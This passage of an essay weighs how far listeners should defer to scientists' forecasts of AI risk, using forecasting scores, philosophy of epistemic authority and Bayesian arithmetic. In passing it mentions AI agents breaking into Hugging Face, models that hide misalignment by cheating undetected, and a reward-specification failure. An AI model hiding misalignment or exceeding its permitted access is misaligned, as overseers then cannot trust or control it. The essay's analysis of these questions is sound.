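The forecasts for mathematics and software were good. The forecasters were further off on money and public opinion, where they had less data to extrapolate from. They also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three of the ratings it kept. That gives the forecasters a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

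People who expected AI to overtake humans by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later. This fits the tournament's result that short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts are right. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are weak evidence of when AI will overtake people or how hard it will be to align.

### The Millennium Prize

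In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

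The optimists pointed to AI's gold medals at the olympiad and to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems. The pessimists answered that gifted teenagers can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They added that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Some thought AI would need an entirely new design to produce the necessary ideas. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI saying anything serious about these problems.

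On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The organisations behind Lean confirmed the next day that the proof had passed.

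A single event can't show that LEAP's experts were badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 10% chance each has a 65% chance of seeing at least one happen. LEAP also asks many questions, and this one gets attention because the event happened.

The proof is still evidence about whose forecasts were better. An expert who said 50% gave the event five times the probability of one who said 10%, and deserves some credit for that. Forecasters had also underestimated AI in mathematics before, on the benchmarks and the olympiad gold. These surprises aren't independent, since the same advances in training probably caused several of them, but they suggest that experts' forecasts of AI's mathematical ability have been too low systematically, rather than by bad luck.

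The forecast's score also depends on how LEAP resolves the question. Many of the experts who gave low forecasts were thinking of the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. The only award so far took more than seven. If the question requires the award, the forecast for 2027 will count as correct, because the Clay Institute couldn't pay out before late 2028. If it requires only a proof, AI had met the condition before 2027 began. The panel also disagreed about what "substantially assist" means, and one expert noted that AI had to contribute something people probably couldn't have done without it. A 17-million-line proof found with Claude looks like a strong candidate for meeting that standard. The Brier penalty on the 10% forecast is 0.01 if the question resolves as "no" and 0.81 if it resolves as "yes".

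Nobody can score the Clay president's remark, because it has no date or probability. It may have been a fair description of the systems of June 2025, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been badly misled within 17 months. The president's institution chose the problems, so it would be hard to find someone better qualified to judge their difficulty. However, the question was also about how fast AI would improve, and knowing how hard the Riemann hypothesis is doesn't help much with that. A scientist who says AI is nowhere near being dangerous is making the same kind of claim.

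### Near-zero risk and near-certain doom

Some experts give probabilities so extreme that no record of forecasts could support them. Plous gives two notorious examples in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Two months before the Chernobyl accident, a minister responsible for power in Ukraine put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Challenger exploded on the space shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission. If NASA had been right, the chance of a disaster that early would have been about 1 in 4,000.

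Two famous cases can't show how often tiny estimates are wrong, but there is a general reason to distrust them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a listener needs is

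P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's estimate gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose an expert argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01%. A listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 10% if it did. The listener's overall estimate is then 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.5%. This is about fifty times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

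We can assume a 5% chance that an expert's argument has a serious flaw without insulting the expert. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Arguments about superhuman AI have been tested far less than most biomedical papers, so 5% may be too low for them.

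Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the general theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the case, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Lean checks the reasoning in a proof, which is why mathematicians could accept Alpöge's so quickly. Relying on Bengio's mathematics for Scientist AI would also require showing that the system running in the data centre meets the conditions he assumes.

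When an estimate of risk is already close to zero, there is hardly any room below it, so correcting almost any mistake that matters will raise it. This isn't true of moderate estimates, where a flawed argument could have overestimated the risk as easily as underestimated it.

A more serious worry is that the method could make any silly fear look respectable. The answer depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, and the listener has to supply that number:

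| Expert's estimate | Chance of a serious flaw | Risk if the argument is flawed | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 10% | 0.51% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 94.6% |
| 99% | 30% | 10% | 72.3% |

If the risk is 0.1% when the argument fails, the result stays close to the expert's figure, so the formula can't establish that AI is dangerous. To use it, listeners have to ask how worried they would be if they had never heard the reassuring argument. They would hardly worry about a fanciful danger. But reasonable people start with very different levels of worry about a technology that might become more capable than the people controlling it, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

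Experts can better justify a very low estimate of risk when they have several independent arguments for it, as they did with particle colliders. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference in Oxford put the chance at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the number is useless as a probability. But physicists also had a separate reason to think the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Ord and colleagues note that independent arguments reduce the part of the risk that comes from error, because all of them would have to fail at once.

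Optimists about alignment can use the same approach. LeCun's case for calm rests on weak current systems, gradual progress and good safety standards. His confidence would be easier to share if each of these were enough by itself and independent of the others. But gradual progress helps only if people notice problems and know how to fix them, so that argument partly depends on the one about standards. There is also no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, because we have no record of a planet where superhuman AI has existed for a billion years.

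The last two rows of the table apply the test to a pessimist who is 99% sure of doom. To stay at 99%, the pessimist has to believe that the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the chance of survival if there is one, is almost zero. With a 30% chance of a flaw, which seems fair for a long argument about machines that nobody has built, the probability of doom falls to about 72%. That is still terrifying, and it will be higher for a listener who would expect disaster even without the argument. But very few arguments about the future are good enough to justify a probability as high as 99% or as low as 0.01%.

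This test barely changes Hinton's estimate. The middle of his range is 15%, and with the same 5% chance of a flaw and 10% risk if there is one, it becomes 14.75%. The test detects only overconfidence at the extremes, so we can't use it to tell whether 15% should have been 3% or 40%.

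## How far one scientist's word should move a listener

When a doctor says a lump is harmless, the patient can believe it, or treat the doctor's opinion as one strong reason to believe it and weigh that against a family history of cancer. Philosophers disagree about which is more reasonable. Someone who reads that Hinton thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence can likewise adopt his belief or only lean towards it.

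### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends adopting an authority's belief. She argues that the belief gives listeners a reason that replaces their other reasons and "is not simply added to them", which is known as preemption. Listeners still remember their old reasons but stop using them. This holds whatever the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, listeners would have had reason to believe the opposite too.

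Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Drivers who accept the law's authority stop at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing their hurry against the fine. For beliefs, she sets a condition. Listeners must judge, as conscientiously as they can, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out themselves. (In another version, they must judge that the resulting belief is more likely to survive their own reflection.)

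Raz argues mainly from track records. Suppose an authority is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a listener on 60, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the authority will be right on 32 of those. A listener who always follows the authority gets 80 right. Another listener gives their own opinion some weight, and so overrules the authority in a quarter of the disagreements. If they choose those cases no better than at random, they lose 8 right answers and gain 3, which leaves them with 75.

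Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) replies that these results don't support preemption. Listeners who weigh all their reasons also get 80 right if they always find that the authority's word outweighs the rest. They can do better by overruling the authority only when they are almost certain. If they do that on 4 of the 100 questions and are right on 3, their score rises to 82.

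Zagzebski accepts that someone can lose their authority by making an outrageous claim, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey points out that patients can recognise this as outrageous only by comparing it with what they already know, and under preemption they are not supposed to use that knowledge. She also worries about people who grew up in a cult and conscientiously judge that its leader is their best guide. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, under which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

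A newspaper reader who has never thought about alignment could honestly judge that Hinton is more likely to be right about it than they are. That satisfies Zagzebski's condition, but the condition is weak because it compares Hinton only with the reader. Someone who answers 52 of 100 questions correctly meets it if the listener answers 50 correctly. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) therefore separates authority, which is relative to the listener, from expertise, which requires passing a fixed threshold. The definition of authority it favours also requires a substantial lead over the listener. Hinton may well have that lead over most readers, but nobody has shown that he or any other eminent scientist passes a threshold for judging how hard alignment is. A reader who heard LeCun first could have made the same judgment about him and adopted the opposite belief.

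### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks listeners should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with the other evidence. A jury does this when it hears experts for both the prosecution and the defence. Advisers have to be reasonably reliable, and they should also be able to explain their view and answer questions about it.

She gives the example of Matilda, a cancer doctor who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda was away when the test results arrived, and a competent colleague had time to tell her only the diagnosis. What Matilda says is true, and she may even know it, but she can't answer the patient's questions. A physicist who has picked up an opinion on alignment from a friend in AI is in the same position. Interviewers could find out whether a physicist's opinion is secondhand in this way by asking which systems the physicist means and what evidence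 would change their mind.

Sometimes a listener can't evaluate any of the explanation. Few jurors know anything about gunshot residue, for instance, but Lackey argues that they may still have good evidence that the forensic scientist is reliable. Laboratories can provide such evidence by testing their staff on samples whose origin they know. Nobody can test scientists on alignment this way, because there are no known answers about superintelligence to check theirs against.

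Lackey adds that even when listeners can't tell which expert is right, they can tell who explains the issues clearly and who listens to objections. This helps them choose whom to learn from, but a clear and patient speaker can still be wrong, and listeners will sometimes mistake confidence for clarity.

*To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that people should not always replace their own reasons with an authority's, nor always add the authority's reasons to their own. That seems right for alignment. If Hinton explains how training on people's ratings works, a reader can take his word for it, since other specialists would correct him if he were wrong. His estimate of the chance of extinction has had no such check, so it should be only one consideration among others.

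### Better informed, or better at judging

An expert can be worth listening to because they have more information or because they are better at working out what information implies. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls the first kind a database expert and the second an analyst expert. His subject is how beliefs should follow objective chances, but the distinction applies to people too.

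Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows why it matters, using a weather forecaster. If she is drunk, she may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusion. If she is sober but doesn't know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds, her judgment is fine but her information is incomplete. Suppose she gives rain a 5% chance. The listener shouldn't copy the 5%, but should ask what she would say if she knew about the seeding. As a formula, where P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X for what the listener knows and the adviser doesn't:

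P(rain | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(rain | X)

In 2018, years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Pinker called the fear of runaway AI confused. Even a reader who trusts Pinker's judgment completely should ask what Pinker would think after learning about the break-in, and the reader can't find that out from the 2018 text.

Leike has inside access to Anthropic's models, so he is plausibly a database expert on them. To count as an analyst expert on alignment difficulty, a scientist must have shown skill at drawing conclusions from this kind of evidence. Nobody has yet had the chance to show that skill for systems far more capable than people.

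Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his weather forecaster said it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude she had gone mad. Listeners also can't be certain they are good at picking advisers.

A listener can also trust a source on one subject but not another. *Local Trust* gives the example of the US National Weather Service, which deserves trust about rain but not about Nvidia's share price in ten years. It also shows that trusting someone doesn't require adopting their numbers. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of rain is 40%. Alice, a good forecaster, says 75%, but the listener has noticed that it rains on only 70% of the days when she says this. The listener would do better to let Alice place their bets than to rely on their own 40%, and better still to use 70%. Similarly, someone could think Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction is better than their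 own and still adjust it.

### The calculation

Bayes' rule turns the adviser view into arithmetic. It requires a precise claim, so let "alignment is hard" mean that ten years of serious effort won't produce a reliable way to align systems far more capable than people. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the scientist's statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The listener writes their starting belief as odds and multiplies:

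odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that an eminent scientist would say "hard" 60% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the scientist say "hard" multiplies the listener's odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which moves the listener to 60%. If a proven expert would say "hard" 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't, hearing it from that expert multiplies the odds by 9 and moves the listener to 90%.

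| Belief before | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

Nobody has measured these ratios for statements about alignment. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to being right 60% of the time on evenly balanced questions. The best expert on each topic was right that often when Wen and colleagues asked which of two research ideas had worked better. Those questions were easier and already had answers, so 1.5 may be too high for statements about alignment. Justifying a ratio of 9 would take a long record of correct answers to similar questions.

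Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular laureate is one of the rare people with a ratio of 9, and that otherwise the laureate's ratio is 1.5. The laureate would then say "hard" 63% of the time if alignment is hard (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%) and 37% of the time if it isn't. Hearing "hard" would move the listener from 50% to 63%, only three percentage points higher than if the ratio were known to be 1.5.

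The ratio also depends on what the speaker usually says. In the next table the listener starts at 50%, and every speaker says either "hard" or "easy".

| Speaker | Says "hard" if it is | Says "hard" if it isn't | Listener after "hard" | Listener after "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent scientist | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Proven expert | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Habitual pessimist | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
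| Habitual optimist | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

Another warning from a habitual pessimist should hardly move a listener, while the same warning from a habitual optimist should move them as much as a proven expert's would. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed late, so their alarm deserves notice. But Bengio was reacting to the speed of AI's progress rather than to new evidence that alignment is hard, so his change of mind is weaker evidence about difficulty than the last row suggests. A change of mind should also be counted only once. Hinton has been giving much the same warning since 2023, and a listener who moves a little further with every interview will end up far too confident.

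How much a scientist's statement should move a listener also depends on how it reached them. Suppose a journalist asks five eminent scientists, whose opinions are independent, and quotes one who says "hard" if any of them does. If each scientist has a 60% chance of saying "hard" when alignment is hard and a 40% chance when it isn't, the chance of such a quote is about 99% if alignment is hard and 92% if it isn't. A reader who knows how the journalist chose the quote, and who thought there was a 50% chance that alignment is hard, should raise that to only 52%.

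When a scientist gives a number, it can be a mistake to move towards it. Suppose a scientist thought there was a 14% chance that alignment is hard (odds of 1 to 6), ran some experiments, and now says 33% (odds of 1 to 2). The experiments tripled the scientist's odds. Now suppose a listener who didn't know about the experiments starts at 67% (odds of 2 to 1). If they trust the scientist's reading of the experiments, they should triple their odds too, to 6 to 1, or 86%. Splitting the difference would have brought them down to 50%. Interviewers could therefore help by asking scientists what they used to think and what changed their mind.

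### When listeners can check the argument

When a scientist gives reasons, a listener can examine them instead of relying on the scientist's reputation. Suppose an argument as good as the scientist's would turn up 50% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which raises a listener's probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 71%.

If the scientist believes alignment is hard only because of this argument, a listener who has assessed it should stay at 71%. Multiplying the odds by the 1.5 for the scientist's name as well would give 79%, but it would count the same argument twice. The full 1.5 applies only if the scientist also has separate evidence, such as unpublished experiments, and part of it applies if that evidence overlaps with the argument. If the argument fails and the scientist has nothing else, the name shouldn't change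 the listener's estimate at all.

A scientist's eminence matters least when a computer can check the proof. After Lean accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, listeners no longer had to consider his eminence when deciding whether to believe the result.

Most arguments about alignment are much harder to check, and most listeners are not very good at checking them. Suppose a newcomer finds 60% of the sound arguments convincing and 50% of the unsound ones. A sound argument is then only 1.2 times as likely to convince them as an unsound one, so their being convinced is weaker evidence than the scientist's name provided. The common advice to ignore the name and judge the argument is therefore good for people with some training but bad for everyone else. Newcomers may learn more from how other specialists respond to the argument than from their own reaction.

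### The dispute over modesty

The listener's own opinion has so far served only as a starting point, but people also dispute how much it should count against the experts' opinions. Two long arguments on this question appeared in the autumn of 2017. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other equally well-placed person, and almost none when experts know much more.

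Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. A bystander who knows only this should say 60%, since nothing favours either of them. Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, because the right answer can't depend on which of them is answering. When one person is much better informed, the other should accept that person's view instead of splitting the difference, just as someone with a sundial should accept the time on an atomic clock.

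Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he describes concluding from economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at enormous cost to the country. The bank later changed its policy under a new governor, and growth picked up. Yudkowsky thinks an amateur could be right about this because the bank's officials gained nothing personally from better policy, and nobody outside could make money by correcting them. But amateurs should hardly ever expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mistake in a share price can profit from it.

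*Book review* (2017) places the book between too much respect for institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. It adds that people who claim to see what institutions have missed should have decent evidence that they are above average. Yudkowsky's position requires both that experts are often wrong for reasons like the bank's and that outsiders can tell when they are. The Japanese example supports both claims, but it is one success that he selected himself.

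Lewis accepts that experts can be badly wrong, but asks why their critic would be more reliable. If economists have an ideological bias, for example, amateur economists probably share it, and the professionals still know more. He thinks even the best-known contrarians resemble venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. He suggests that people who think they have found a decisive argument test it by showing it to the experts and seeing how many change their minds.

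Most philosophers who study disagreement reject modesty as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. Lewis admits this problem and exempts modesty from its own rule, a solution he calls inelegant. Modesty also requires people to decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that no bomb could be vastly more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Choosing between the two groups required some understanding of the question itself.

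For alignment, Yudkowsky's approach means looking at what experts gain or lose by being right. AI companies benefit if people think their products are manageable, while safety organisations raise money because people think the danger is serious. Hardly anyone will be penalised for having been wrong about superintelligence. These incentives are a good reason to doubt that expert opinion is as reliable as a share price, but they don't show whether experts are too worried or not worried enough. Lewis's rule is to have little confidence in any answer when experts disagree. Neither approach would justify a large change in a listener's view because of one famous scientist's opinion.

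Lewis also recommends that people keep two numbers, one for how things look "by my lights" and another for what they believe after taking everyone else's opinions into account. The economist Scott Sumner does something similar. He has long argued that central banks create too little money, but says that if he became dictator, he should follow his profession's consensus.

Lewis thinks it is usually more helpful to publish the estimate you formed before deferring to others than the one you reached afterwards. Suppose Adam's estimate is 80%, and Beatrice has moved from 40% to 60% because of him. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, then averages all three and gets 60%. The three original estimates average only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's estimate one and a half times.

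In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the existential risk from AI above 50%, but that he gave 10 to 20% to take account of people who thought it was lower. Newspapers mostly repeat the lower figure. Someone who averages that figure with the estimates of optimists such as LeCun counts the optimists twice.

### Setting deference by track record

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on how much Yudkowsky's word should count. A few months earlier, Yudkowsky had announced that humanity was almost certain to lose to misaligned AI. Garfinkel noticed that the announcement had a large effect on readers although it contained no substantial new arguments, and he took this as a sign that people were deferring to Yudkowsky.

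Yudkowsky's estimates had an obvious claim to extra weight because he had probably thought about the subject for longer than anybody else and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel countered with a list of Yudkowsky's earlier beliefs. As a young man, Yudkowsky had thought that nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Later he was very confident that AI would jump suddenly to superhuman ability, even though, in Garfinkel's view, the arguments for this still had large gaps at the time. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

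Garfinkel argued that being first with an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they were overconfident. People who accept an idea after resisting it have at least shown that they can change their minds.

In later reflections he withdrew part of this. He had collected the examples by reading old papers and mailing lists, and had picked those that came to mind first. He had called them cherry-picked in the post but hadn't explained how he found them, which he later considered a significant oversight. He also said that he hadn't really shown how to weigh the bad predictions against the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

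A made-up example shows why it matters how a listener found a speaker's failed predictions. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be a good judge or a dramatist. A good judge says "hard" 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it isn't. A dramatist says it 95% and 80% of the time. If the speaker says "hard", the listener's probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 67%. The listener then learns that the speaker once made two dramatic predictions that failed.

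| | Chance that a good judge has two such failures | Chance that a dramatist does | Listener's belief that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the failures | – | – | 67% |
| Failures from a fair sample of predictions | 5% | 30% | 57% |
| Failures from a search through decades of writing | 50% | 90% | 63% |

Failures reduce the speaker's influence less than half as much when somebody went looking for them, because even a good judge who writes for decades will have a few. A fair record must also include successes. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

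Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that many people rely on him too much. But he argued that nearly everyone who opens up a new subject has a mixed record, and that people with clean records often have them because they never made bold claims. Some may look better calibrated only because they publish estimates already adjusted for other people's opinions, while Yudkowsky publishes his own view. Ngo thought listeners should defer mainly when deciding which ideas to take seriously, and worry less about exact probabilities.

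Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the probabilities matter a great deal to anyone making decisions now. Money spent on preventing extinction from a pandemic achieves its purpose only if AI doesn't kill everyone. For someone who gives AI doom a 50% chance, that halves the value of the work. A 95% chance divides the value by 20, and a 99.99% chance divides it by 10,000. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%, but other commenters doubted that his real estimate was that extreme.

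Ngo answered that a funder shouldn't adopt anybody's probability in this way. A funder could instead give each serious view of the problem a share of the budget, and spend that share on the projects that matter most under that view. A funder who gave Yudkowsky's view 20% of the budget would still spend money on preventing pandemics, however certain of doom Yudkowsky was. But somebody still has to choose the shares, and as Shah pointed out, raising a view's share from 10% to 20% doubles the money for its projects.

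## What to do when eminent scientists disagree

The Turing laureates disagree about whether AI companies know how to control what they are building. Hinton and Bengio say they don't, while LeCun sees control as an ordinary engineering job. Newspapers usually present the dispute as two against one, which is accurate on that question. But Bengio and LeCun are both optimistic that serious effort could produce a reliable method, though they have different methods in mind. The rest of this section is mostly about whether companies can control their systems.

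In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman listed five similar checks on scientists: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

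### Arguments

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which anyone can check. The claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is exoteric, but most of the premises that matter here are esoteric, such as the claim that training on people's ratings leaves a model's goals uncertain. A novice can still look for signs of who knows more by watching the experts debate. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's evidence and the other never answers the rebuttals, that is some sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because people can train for them.

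LeCun offered the reassurance that developers can fine-tune models not to give dangerous answers. Bengio had already warned, in an 11 September blog post summarised by Dong Jing (2026) in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, that companies may only be hiding misalignment, because their methods reward and select AIs that cheat without getting caught. LeCun's best-known remarks from the autumn don't address this problem, but elsewhere he gives a more substantial answer, which is to build systems that choose every action by explicit objectives, including guardrails they cannot override. Hinton and Bengio could reply that somebody still has to write those objectives correctly, which OpenAI's researchers failed to do for a boat-racing game.

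This exchange favours Hinton and Bengio a little. LeCun's comments about his opponents' state of mind in his interview with Forlini also count slightly against him. He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes AI risk seriously, "super toxic", and said its adherents in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". But journalists choose the liveliest quotes, so a novice who has read only newspapers has seen a poor record of the debate.

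Even if Hinton is winning the argument, that doesn't support any particular probability. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, Wood (2026) reports Hinton saying that experts are guessing at the odds. Hinton told the BBC the same week that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, but that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be smarter than them.

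### Credentials and track records

Goldman treats a degree or a prize as a record of other experts' agreement that the holder has mastered their field. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share the Turing Award, so it gives no reason to favor one of them over the others. Hinton's Nobel Prize and Bengio's citations would favor either man only if they measured knowledge of alignment. Bengio works on alignment full-time, which is a better reason to defer to him than his citations or Hinton's prize could provide for either man.

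Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Success is also stronger evidence of expertise when there are many ways to fail. Nobody lands a spacecraft on the Moon by luck, but someone who says only that a problem is "hard" or "easy" has a good chance of being right by luck.

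All three laureates were right about neural networks, and all three have misjudged how fast AI would advance. Hinton overestimated its progress in radiology. LeCun underestimated AI in January 2022, when he told podcast host Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year. Bengio admits that ChatGPT surprised him. These are single errors that critics went looking for, so we can't use them to rank the three men. None of the men has a record of predictions about alignment itself.

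### Interests on both sides

An outsider can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of their better drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to make sponsorship worth checking.

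LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own AI company, AMI Labs. Strict regulation or a frightened public would hurt its business. Bengio runs LawZero, which gets money from governments that consider the danger serious and his solution plausible. Hinton co-founded a foundation that has a purpose only if AI is dangerous. All three would also be embarrassed to turn out wrong after saying so much in public.

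Whole research communities can have interests too. Goldman warns that researchers competing for funds may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. This could apply to machine-learning researchers as much as to safety researchers. Such bias is hard for a novice to correct for, because the other researchers who could point it out usually share it.

It is harder to tell whether company executives' warnings serve their interests. LeCun told Forlini that when Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, they are speaking against their commercial interest, which makes them more believable. Other critics suspect them of wanting rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which would make them less believable. An outsider can't easily tell which is true, and on the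 whole the two sides' interests give little reason to prefer either one.

### Changing sides

People often find Hinton and Bengio convincing because they turned against their life's work. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of mind can add weight to what they say, provided it seems to come from evidence and no bias explains it better. He gives as a likely example Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted the evidence for climate change until his own team re-examined the temperature records. He contrasts Muller with Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who thinks a piece of an alien spacecraft may be in our solar system. Loeb is risking his reputation, which could mean that he has good evidence or that he enjoys the attention.

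To apply this test, a listener should ask what the scientists stood to lose by changing their minds. Hinton gave up his post at Google in 2023 and publicly questioned the value of what he had built. But he was 75, and the change made him much more famous, so Loeb's case is relevant as well. Bengio became alarmed two years before he founded LawZero, so its funding can't explain his alarm. His later optimism came with his own design, which his institute needed money to build, so it deserves no extra weight.

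If a warning from a typical eminent scientist has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a warning that goes against the scientist's own interest might have a ratio of 2. It would then move a listener from 50% to 67% instead of 60%, which is a modest gain. Listeners should also remember that they hear about some conversions more than others, since a pioneer who turns against his invention makes a better story than Dalrymple quietly lowering his estimate. LeCun hasn't changed his mind, but that isn't evidence against him, because somebody who was right all along would have had no reason to change.

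### Why counting names misleads

The most common way to check an expert's claim is to see whether other experts agree, often by comparing lists of famous names. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

The followers needn't be slavish for this to hold. Suppose scientist X says alignment is hard and scientist Y agrees. Y's agreement adds weight only if

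P(Y agrees | X says "hard", and it is) > P(Y agrees | X says "hard", and it isn't)

A scientist's agreement with a colleague is evidence only if the scientist would be less likely to agree if the colleague were wrong. If the scientist would agree 80% of the time either way, the listener learns nothing from the agreement. A scientist can pass this test by having separate evidence, such as a different experiment, or by looking for flaws in the colleague's reasoning that the colleague missed and finding none. So Bengio's agreement with Hinton is worth more if Bengio first tried to refute him.

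Most real opinions are neither copies nor fully independent. The previous section's likelihood ratio of 1.5 moved a listener from 50% to 60% after one scientist said "hard". If four independent scientists say it, the odds rise by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the listener reaches 84%. If three of them are repeating the fourth, the listener should stay at 60%. For cases in between, a common rule of thumb treats n voices with correlation ρ as

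n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

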